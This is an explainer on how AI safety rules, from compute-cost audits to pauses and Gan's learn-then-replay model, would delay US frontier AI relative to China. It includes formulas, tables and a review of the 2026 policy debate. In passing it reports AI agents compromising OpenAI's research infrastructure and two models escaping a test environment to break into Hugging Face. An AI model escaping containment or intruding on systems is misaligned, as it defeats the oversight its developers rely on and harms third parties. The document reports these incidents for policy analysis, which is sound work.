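# Which AI Safety Measures Slow a Country's AI Progress, and by How Much

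## The claim that AI safety rules would hand the lead to China

AI safety measures are laws or voluntary company commitments meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. They range from a complete halt in the development of stronger systems to a duty to publish a document about safety. American and Chinese companies are competing to build frontier models, the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones. In the United States, opponents of safety measures often argue that China will take the lead if Washington restrains American companies and Beijing does not restrain Chinese ones. This China argument assumes that a rule causes frontier delay, meaning that a country's developers reach a given capability later than they otherwise would. It also assumes that the delay uses up the country's lead, the number of months by which the follower trails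 the leader in reaching the same capability.

In June 2026, David Sacks, a technology investor and President Donald Trump's former "AI czar", said the US was only six to nine months ahead of China in AI and warned that overregulation could hand China the advantage (reported in Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Other estimates of the gap differ. In September, after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, Sacks told them in a post to slow down by themselves if they thought it right, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (quoted in Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

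During Trump's trip to Ireland that same weekend, a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), a news report on the trip, he also conceded that "we can put guardrails", but didn't name any.

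On CNN on 13 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson urged resistance to "some sort of emergency moratorium" from Congress. *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that he repeated the point to reporters two days later. He added that AI companies "can self-regulate", and also said that independent auditors and transparency from developers were needed.

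### What makes frontier models better

A rule can slow AI progress only by affecting something that progress depends on. One input is compute, the computing power that developers use to train, study and run models. Their compute grows as they spend more on chips and as newer chips do more work per dollar. Better methods, such as improved training techniques, can produce more capable models with the same compute. Models also need data, including text, code and, increasingly, practice tasks with answers that a computer can check. Finally, progress requires skilled researchers and engineers to devise improvements and make them work.

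*Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI's account of work in its own laboratory, describes how these inputs come together. Researchers design a possible improvement and write tests to judge it. They build the software to try it at scale, watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add successful ideas to a main training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole cycle. Compute is also a limit, and OpenAI expects that it may become a tighter one as other bottlenecks ease. How much a rule slows progress therefore depends on which input it reduces. Taking a little of a plentiful input may cause no delay, but cutting the scarcest one can delay all the work that depends on it.

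AI itself has recently become one of the inputs. Researchers now delegate tasks to agents, which are models that write code and run programs over many steps without a person directing each one. In November 2026 OpenAI published new figures in a follow-up also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 23% without human intervention in March and 46% by October. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), from The Rundown AI, reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

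The averages cover tasks with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but only about a quarter of the harder coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate, and some from stronger models.

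Researchers' use of agents has grown faster than the agents' success. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Running time measures activity, though, and not the quality of the work. The OpenAI staff who gave interviews complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training.

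None of these figures measures how much faster the frontier moves. The closest estimate is for OpenAI's rival Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Rundown AI notes that METR judged AI assistance likely to explain most of the acceleration, but had no controlled experiment to go on, and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and it may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. If a developer's best model does speed up work on the next one, a rule that keeps the model from the developer's own researchers slows that work, while a rule that keeps it only from customers still lets the researchers use it.

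### Where a rule can act

A frontier model passes through roughly four stages, and a rule can act at any of them.

It begins with training and research, where developers test ideas and run the large computations that produce a model. Next, the developer uses the model inside the company, especially for AI research, whether or not the public has access yet. Then the developer releases it as an app or as a service that other programs can call. Last, businesses and public bodies build it into their own work, which can take much longer because a hospital or a bank, for example, has to change its procedures and satisfy its own regulators.

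Because the stages overlap, a delay in one need not delay the others. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and a rule makes it wait 30 days before release. Customers get the model on 31 March, but the developer's researchers can use it from 1 March. If they had planned to start training its successor on 15 March, they can still do so. The Rundown AI describes this as a competitive advantage, since laboratories that build frontier models can use them internally first.

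Something close to the example happened in June 2026, when the White House banned two advanced Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The United States had no safety law specific to AI, so, as Garekar recounts, the administration used export-control law. This kind of ban takes a finished model off the market, but it does not by itself stop a company from training the next one.

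A delay at one stage does slow other stages, though more gradually. Sales help pay for chips, so a developer that cannot release its models for a long time may end up with less compute. It also has to wait longer for customers to find faults and uses that it missed. A rule that applies only at release can still take researchers away from research if they must prepare the tests. These effects depend on how much the developer has in spare resources and how long the delay lasts, so a year without sales would matter more than two weeks.

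A halt in training delays every later stage of the models it affects, but companies can still keep using existing models or start using them. A rule for businesses may instead delay adoption and have little effect on the laboratories that train the models. For example, if a regulator requires banks to audit an AI system before it decides on loans, the banks will adopt it later.

In what follows, "lead" means a lead at the frontier, which is having the most capable AI models. A country could have the world's most capable model in one of its laboratories and still trail in the number of firms that use AI. A rule on business use could slow a country's adoption of AI without slowing its progress at the frontier.

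### Five kinds of measure

A pause is a halt in making frontier models more capable, for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing is a milder measure that deliberately slows the gains without stopping them. OpenAI carried out a partial pause in the summer of 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI says that it did not halt all research. The company made this decision itself, whereas the moratorium that Johnson opposes would be an act of Congress.

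Compute caps are easily confused with compute thresholds. A cap forbids a developer to use more than a certain amount of computing power for a training run or for research, while a threshold is an amount above which extra duties apply. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, but may still train a model of any size.

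Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. It becomes release approval if the developer needs an authority's consent to release the model. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 does not go that far, because it lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. Sacks himself explained a 30-day review period for advanced models, concerned mainly with cyber risks, in an interview summarised in Fox's *David Sacks warns overregulation could cost US the AI race to China*.

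Transparency mandates require AI developers to disclose safety policies, test results or similar information, and incident reporting rules require them to tell an authority about specified safety failures. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, combines the two by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. OpenAI has asked for the law to also make companies, itself included, publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

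Liability rules decide when a developer must pay for harm that its system causes. They influence developers through the expected cost of a failure, without requiring tests or a waiting period. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless. The European Union's strict product-liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026 (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks argues that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies. He told the executives who wanted to slow down that they already faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

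In public debate, the word "regulation" covers all five. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quotes Johnson talking about an emergency moratorium on CNN. In the summary of the same interview that accompanies *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026), however, the warning is that China will overtake the United States if the government "begins to regulate AI development". That wording would also cover the auditors and the transparency that Johnson endorsed two days later. The question Trump was asked in Ireland also combined slowing down with regulation, and his answer did not separate them.

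Sacks estimates the lead at six to nine months. To know whether a measure would use that up, we also need to estimate how long it would delay work at the frontier, and there is no reason to expect a moratorium and an audit to cause the same delay.

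## How to convert the cost of a rule into days of delay

A rule may make a company spend money, make it wait or take up its staff's attention, and each causes frontier delay in a different way.

### Money, time and the critical path

Suppose a developer plans a $1 billion training run. A rule that makes it pay $10 million for an audit adds 1% to the cost. If the auditors work while the model trains, the audit causes no direct delay, and the developer loses only what the $10 million would have bought. A rule that makes the developer wait 30 days before starting the run costs almost nothing in fees, but the model arrives 30 days late, and the developer can't pay to shorten the wait.

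The 30-day wait is a one-off delay, so a year later the developer is still 30 days behind where it would have been. When a rule lowers the rate of progress instead, the delay keeps growing. If research goes 10% slower, a year's work takes about 41 days longer, and three years' work takes about 122 days longer. (A slowdown by a fraction s turns T years of work into T/(1 − s) years.) After about nine months, the 10% slowdown has caused more delay than the 30-day wait.

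Whether a task causes delay also depends on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date. If training takes 90 days and the company's lawyers spend 30 of them writing a safety document, the document doesn't delay the model. But if the engineers who repair faults in the training run have to write it, and the run stands idle for 10 days while they do, the model is 10 days late. A task can also move onto the critical path by taking longer. A test that runs alongside 30 days of product preparation delays the release only if it takes more than 30 days, so a 45-day test delays it by 15.

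### A formula for costs in money

A cost in money needs one more step. Suppose the compute behind frontier models grows by a factor g each year, and a rule adds a fraction c to the cost of a training run. On the same budget, the developer can now afford only 1/(1 + c) of the compute it had planned to use. It has to wait until normal growth makes up the difference, which takes d years, where g^d = 1 + c. Solving for d gives the frontier delay:

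d = ln(1 + c) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If compute grows fourfold a year, an extra cost of 1% causes a delay of about 3 days, 2% about 5 days and 10% about 25 days. Doubling the cost of training causes a six-month delay. The delays do not add up across runs, so a developer that pays 1% extra on every run for ten years stays about 3 days behind throughout.

Fourfold growth is a cautious assumption. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its regularly updated *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Spending on training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance as a year earlier, which together give roughly fivefold growth. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Training runs can grow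 faster than the supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it, but not forever.

The formula also assumes that a model's capability depends on the compute that went into it, and that the developer's budget is fixed. Neither is quite true. If investors cover the extra 1%, the developer buys as many chips as before and loses no time. If the developer has spare cash but can't find more chips, a fee doesn't slow it down either, although a test that occupies its chips does. c should include only the costs that the rule adds. For example, a law requiring tests for dangerous abilities adds no testing cost for a company that already runs them.

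### Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander made this kind of calculation in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in November 2025. He mainly considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal, which call for safety policies, tests and disclosure from the largest developers.

Alexander estimated the yearly budgets of two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million. Since companies pay higher salaries, he assumed similar work would cost a developer $25 million if it had to do the work itself. He expected the training of GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, to cost $25 billion to $75 billion. At the lower figure, testing would add 0.1% to the cost.

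He then asked some people who worked at AI laboratories whether this seemed right. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. Alexander added "maybe another 1%" for rules that safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. By his count, the United States had ten times as much compute as China. An extra cost of 2% would reduce the compute it could put into a model from 10 times China's best to about 9.8 times. By the formula above, that is a delay of about 5 days.

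Most of these inputs are guesses. Alexander estimated the two nonprofits' budgets, chose the $25 million "for the sake of argument", and forecast the price of a model that did not yet exist. The tenfold adjustment comes from an unstated number of unnamed people, and the second 1% is for rules that had not yet been written. His figure for METR was probably too low. METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, which is what Alexander allowed for the whole organisation.

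That error is small compared with a training cost of $25 billion. The training cost itself affects the estimate much more, because the delay depends on the rule's cost as a fraction of it. If a frontier run cost $2.5 billion, the same $25 million would be 1% of it, the tenfold adjustment would raise that to 10%, and the delay would be 25 days instead of 3.

The adjustment also mixes units. The laboratory staff included delay in their cost estimates, which they expressed as a share of the training budget, so the formula has to convert that delay into chips and then back into days. If a rule holds up a run for two weeks, the frontier delay is two weeks, however small a share of the budget that represents.

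Alexander concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, that there could be ten such rules, each adding 10%, and that this might change the outcome of a close race. Together, the ten rules would double the cost of training, and the formula gives a delay of six months, the low end of Sacks's estimate of the lead. But Alexander argues that selling advanced chips to China would change the balance far more.

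### A check on the method

The formula can also convert the tenfold compute advantage that Alexander cites into time. If compute grows fourfold a year, the advantage is worth ln(10)/ln(4) years, or about 20 months. Alexander equates it with one to two years, but Sacks puts the lead at six to nine months. Something other than compute must be keeping China closer than the formula predicts.

Part of the answer may be that Alexander compares the two countries' total computing power, which no single model uses in full. American companies divide their chips among several rival laboratories and many customers, and a Chinese developer can narrow the gap by putting a larger share of its chips into one model.

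Better methods also contribute to progress, by reducing the compute needed to reach a given performance. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast this happens. Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves about every 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency improves fourfold each year, and a group led by Gundlach estimated threefold. Alexander thinks that most such advances soon spread to the other country or are stolen by its spies. If both countries' methods improve threefold a year while their compute grows fourfold, each country's models improve as though its compute were growing twelvefold a year. A laggard with a tenth of the leader's compute would then need only about 11 months to reach the leader's current level.

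| Assumed growth per year | Delay from 1% extra cost | From 2% | From 10% | Time value of a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (computing power of chips sold) | 4 days | 8 days | 38 days | 30 months |
| 4-fold (the assumption used here) | 3 days | 5 days | 25 days | 20 months |
| 5-fold (frontier training compute since 2020) | 2 days | 4 days | 22 days | 17 months |
| 12-fold (4-fold compute, 3-fold better methods) | 1 day | 3 days | 14 days | 11 months |

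So the formula probably overstates the delay from a monetary cost. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of only seven or eight months in practice, then a 1% cost causes a proportionate delay of about one day. This correction is rough because China may also stay close by copying, which the leading country can't do.

The last row of the table assumes that methods keep improving at the same pace. That improvement depends on people's work, so a rule might slow it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data brought a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. The experiments were tiny compared with frontier training runs, but they suggest how much a developer could lose if a rule took up the time of the people who prepare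 its data, even if the rule didn't affect its chip budget.

### Krishnan's objection

Rohit Krishnan describes this kind of loss in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, his reply to Alexander on the blog Strange Loop Canon. He argues that the figure of 1–2% holds only if a company can keep its safety work strictly separate from everything else, which no organisation can do. People wait for one another's approval, hold more meetings and try fewer ideas in a month, which Krishnan calls "coordination friction". He adds that more compliance work may put off the young researchers whom laboratories most want to hire, and that uncertainty about the law makes companies cautious. In his view, these effects compound and outweigh the direct cost.

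Krishnan's example is Facebook's legal department. He estimates that it has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but thinks it slows the business by far more than that. He has no measurement of the slowdown, and the number of lawyers is also uncertain. When a reader questioned it, he explained that he had "triangulated" it from an older figure and that it probably included other staff. He also grants that Facebook presumably thinks the lawyers are worth it, since they prevent other trouble.

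In the comments on Strange Loop Canon, Alexander replied that raising his estimate to account for friction would count it twice. He had already multiplied the direct cost of 0.1% by ten because laboratory staff had told him about complexity, personnel and delay. Krishnan was "quite happy to accept 1-2%" as an insider's view of the extra cost, but said that Alexander was treating friction as a tax when it is a limit on how fast an organisation can move.

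A 2% tax on training causes a one-off delay of 5 days. If a rule instead slows research by 2%, the delay grows, reaching about 7 days after one year and 22 after three. So if Alexander is right that the effect is about 2%, it makes little difference at first whether his model or Krishnan's is right. Krishnan's objection matters if friction slows research by something like 10%, which would mean a delay of four months after three years. Neither of them offers evidence that would settle whether the true figure is nearer 2% or 10%.

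The larger figure may be too high for the rules Alexander had in mind. Krishnan notes that the big laboratories already spend enormous sums on testing and monitoring their models, so much of the friction would exist without a law. One reader with many friends in AI research replied that compliance work on frontier models is mostly applied research on tests, which people are generally happy to do. Both this reply and the worry about hiring are anecdotal.

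### What happened to French firms

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, 2023) studies whether regulation reduces innovation by more than its direct cost would lead us to expect. It uses French labour regulations, many of which apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. If the rules discourage innovation, firms just below that size should be the most reluctant to innovate, because a successful invention may force them to grow to 50 employees.

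The data fit this prediction. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms usually innovate more when demand in their markets rises for reasons outside their control, but those just under the threshold respond much less. Aghion and his colleagues then fitted an economic model to the data and estimated that the regulations act like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduce total innovation across the economy by about 5.4%.

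This supports Krishnan to some extent, because the loss of innovation is about twice as large, in percentage terms, as the equivalent tax. If an AI rule lowered the rate of frontier research by 5.4%, the delay would be about 21 days for each year it remained in force, several times what Alexander's figures imply.

But there is good reason not to apply this number to frontier AI. The French firms innovated less largely because they could avoid the rules by staying small, which OpenAI and Google cannot do. A company just below the size at which an AI law applies might hold back in the same way, but such a company is rarely at the frontier. The French rules also concerned employment, and the study counted patents, which are a poor guide to how soon a laboratory trains its next model. Aghion and his colleagues also found that the loss fell on incremental inventions, not radical ones. It is hard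 to say which kind frontier AI research resembles, since laboratories make much of their progress through many small improvements.

A rule can also change what firms choose to attempt. An estimate that starts from testers' salaries, as Alexander's does, will miss this effect unless someone adds it separately.

### Why a day costs more when progress speeds up

The conversion so far treats all days as equal, but developers achieve more in a day when progress is fast. There are signs that progress sped up in 2026.

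The most dramatic sign comes from pretraining, the phase in which a language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. Researchers score its predictions by log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains this measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every word or word fragment in a large body of text, take the negative logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A lower score means better prediction.

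In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published these scores for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of the training data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. This means the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the break and at a rate of about 17% a year after it.

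At the old rate, a developer that waited 30 days missed a reduction in loss of about 0.002. At the new rate, it misses a reduction of about 0.013, which would have taken seven months at the old rate.

Seven is almost certainly too high for progress as a whole, however. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's response to the OpenAI data, that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes later. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so the slow trend before 2026 misses a great deal of progress, which makes the later trend look faster by comparison. OpenAI also admits its code sample was small.

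The fast rate may not last, either. LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that the trend broke when it solved the problem and used two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the data show a company catching up, and suggest that researchers can keep finding improvements while large training runs are stuck and recover some of the lost time later.

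Broader measures show a smaller acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best models gained 6 points a year before September 2024 and 14 points a year afterwards. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared that month. A 30-day delay used to mean losing about half a point of progress on this index, and now means losing a little over one. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found a speed-up on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

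METR similarly estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, and that each company sped up only once. So the two doublings should not be multiplied to get a fourfold speedup of the frontier since the start of 2024.

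Faster progress makes waiting periods more burdensome, but not fees. A 1% fee leaves a developer with about 1% less compute at any pace, and the developer makes up the shortfall sooner when compute grows faster. This takes about 3 days if compute grows fourfold a year, and a little over one day if it grows sixteenfold. A 30-day waiting period lasts 30 days at any pace. If Anthropic is now improving its models at twice the earlier rate, a 30-day wait before training would set it back by about twice as much capability as in the summer of 2025.

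## Pauses and deliberate slowdowns

A pause delays all the work that makes frontier models more capable, whereas a 30-day wait before training holds up only one model. A pause can therefore take far more time than a fee or an audit.

### What counts as a pause

Anyone who writes a pause into a law or an agreement has to decide who stops, which work they stop, for how long, and what happens to the idle chips.

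A pause is unilateral if one company or country stops while its rivals carry on, and mutual if its rivals stop too. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a mutual pause for companies. When a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would halt certain research and tell the other developers, who would halt related work. They would all resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds.

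That pause is also conditional. It lasts as long as the problem does, so its length is less predictable than that of a timed pause. Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, criticises rules under which a company must stop until outside auditors accept its argument that a model is safe. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, he argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing argument of this kind for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects commercial pressure to get such models approved anyway. If the auditors were strict, the company could wait indefinitely because it wouldn't know how to convince them.

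A pause on release does not stop research, and even a pause on training may leave researchers free to design experiments and improve their methods. A pause can also set different limits for different companies. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several options, including freezing every company at its present level and letting laggards catch up with the leader before they stop. If countries paused in the second way, the leading country would lose its whole lead.

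The developer can use the idle chips to serve more customers or to do more safety research. This choice largely determines what the pause achieves, but it does not affect how long the frontier stops advancing.

Under pacing, unlike a pause, development continues. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines pacing as choosing how fast to go based on how well security and institutions are keeping up. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional version in which the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and give companies incentives to move resources out of them once they cross a threshold. The delay depends on how much development slows. A year at 80% of full speed leaves a developer about 2.4 months behind, while a complete halt for a year leaves it 12 months behind.

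### How much time a pause costs

A developer that stops all work on stronger models on 1 January and resumes at its old pace on 1 July will reach every later milestone six months late. A binding pause, meaning one that stops work the developer would otherwise have done, therefore delays frontier progress by about a month for each month it lasts.

The developer may work faster after the pause, however, because it will have more compute if its suppliers keep delivering chips in the meantime. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes that a laboratory's compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. In Gan's scenario, a stretch of development takes 18 months without a pause. If the laboratory halts for a year at the start, it resumes with four times the compute and at twice the initial speed. By Gan's equation,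 it then needs about 11 months to do the same work, so it finishes about 5 months late instead of 12.

The result depends on investors paying for those chips while the laboratory has no better models to show them. The table applies the same equation to two less favourable cases.

| The laboratory's compute | Time needed after a 12-month pause | Final delay |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months throughout | 11 months | 5 months |
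| Stands still during the pause, then doubles every 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| Stands still during the pause, then doubles every 12 months | 22.5 months | 16.5 months |

The square-root rule is an illustrative assumption, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Even in the best case, the laboratory reaches its earliest milestones almost a year late and makes up the time only later, which may give a rival a chance to get ahead.

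A pause that covers only some of the work slows progress less than a full pause. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Anthropic's researchers can keep preparing data and testing ideas, so the January run can be better than the one planned for November. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since Amodei is talking about when one training run starts and Lifland about when a level of capability arrives. However, Lifland's figure comes from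 a forecasting model, and nobody can yet compare it with what happened.

A pause would slow progress more if it drove away investment and staff. The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that recent progress rests on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, and that "a pause probably equals an AI winter". So far investors have taken short delays calmly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the company announced its delay. But investors who tolerate a delay of six weeks may not tolerate one of a year. In a unilateral pause, researchers whose work has stopped can also leave for a developer that is still working, which a fully mutual pause would prevent.

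### Learning first, then catching up

Gan's main question is what a laboratory could do with the time. The laboratory in the model divides its compute among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Capability, written F, runs from 0 for an AI that fully automates software engineering to 1 for an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It grows at the rate

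dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where K is the laboratory's compute and x is the share that goes to capability research. The term φ(F) represents the help that researchers get from their own models, which increases as the models improve.

The pace depends only on F and the amount of research compute, xK, so a laboratory that starts late but uses the same amount at each stage will repeat the original path exactly. Suppose compute quadruples every year, and a laboratory has 100 units at the start and uses 50 for research. If it waits a year, it will have 400 units, and 50 will be one eighth of them instead of one half. The share is still one eighth six months after the delayed start, when the laboratory needs 100 units and has 800, rather than the 200 it would have had at that stage without the delay. In general, if compute grows as e^(Gt), a laboratory that starts τ months late needs its original share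 at each stage multiplied by e^(−Gτ).

Gan bases a policy called "learn-then-replay" on this result. For up to a year, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and leaves its models unchanged. Then it repeats the full-speed path. In the strictest version, it waits the full year, then uses one eighth of its compute for capability research and the rest for safety research. It stays exactly a year behind, though it could have used the extra chips to make up lost time, as in the table's first row.

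The policy has to meet two commitments a regulator might make. A risk ceiling limits the risk, in any month, of a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A development deadline limits how late the laboratory may reach any milestone, so that a rival doesn't overtake it. Gan sets the deadline at 12 months, based on an AI Futures Project estimate that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted.

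Gan writes the monthly danger as

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in operation, and k(F) is the danger of each further step in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger. A pause makes dF/dt zero, which removes the danger of new steps, but the existing model remains dangerous. The effect of a pause on total risk therefore depends on when it begins and how the research compute is used. If the compute goes to customers, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed, and a pause that begins after about month 15 of the 18 raises the total risk. If the compute goes to safety work, knowledge grows at just over twice its usual speed, and a pause that begins as late as almost month 17 still lowers the risk.

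A regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, the final model in the scenario would exceed the ceiling 57-fold, so the laboratory must halve the danger almost six times. If all its compute went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months (the original 18 plus 12). If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy. Under learn-then-replay, safety research must be at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes.

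If safety research is 69% as productive as in Gan's main scenario, the policy leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% for development at full speed. This comparison understates the policy's advantage, because the 75% figure assumes the main scenario's full productivity. Under the policy, customers receive no services for two and a half years and lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a milder version with 7.5 months of learning keeps both promises, and customers lose 4.1%.

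These inputs are judgments. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, along with its view that strict risk assessment would cut the 75% to about 40%, and chose the productivity of safety research to fit. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers that put the danger much lower, with medians of 5% to 10%. Learn-then-replay also relies on safety knowledge from today's models continuing to work on stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless, the policy needs safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

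Gan's assumption that compute keeps quadrupling each year seems the hardest to accept, because the laboratory has no customers for 30 months and sales help to pay for chips. If compute only doubled in the year of learning, repeating the path would take a quarter of the laboratory's compute instead of an eighth. A laboratory that follows the strict version also uses all 12 months of permitted delay, longer than the six to nine months by which Sacks thinks the United States leads.

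### Who is asking the United States to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the letter and lists the number of signatories as 1,224. Amodei was one of them, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Experts quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) said this was because a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

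Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on safety. His plan has three steps: companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks the steps need not come strictly in that order.

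Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would admit them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Admitting evaluators makes a slowdown easier to verify but is not itself a slowdown. Elon Musk also agreed that development should slow. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft to those in favour. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed.

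In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed an American law with speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI, but called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". The second step of his plan could slow the United States and its allies before China has agreed to anything, although he believes they can keep their lead.

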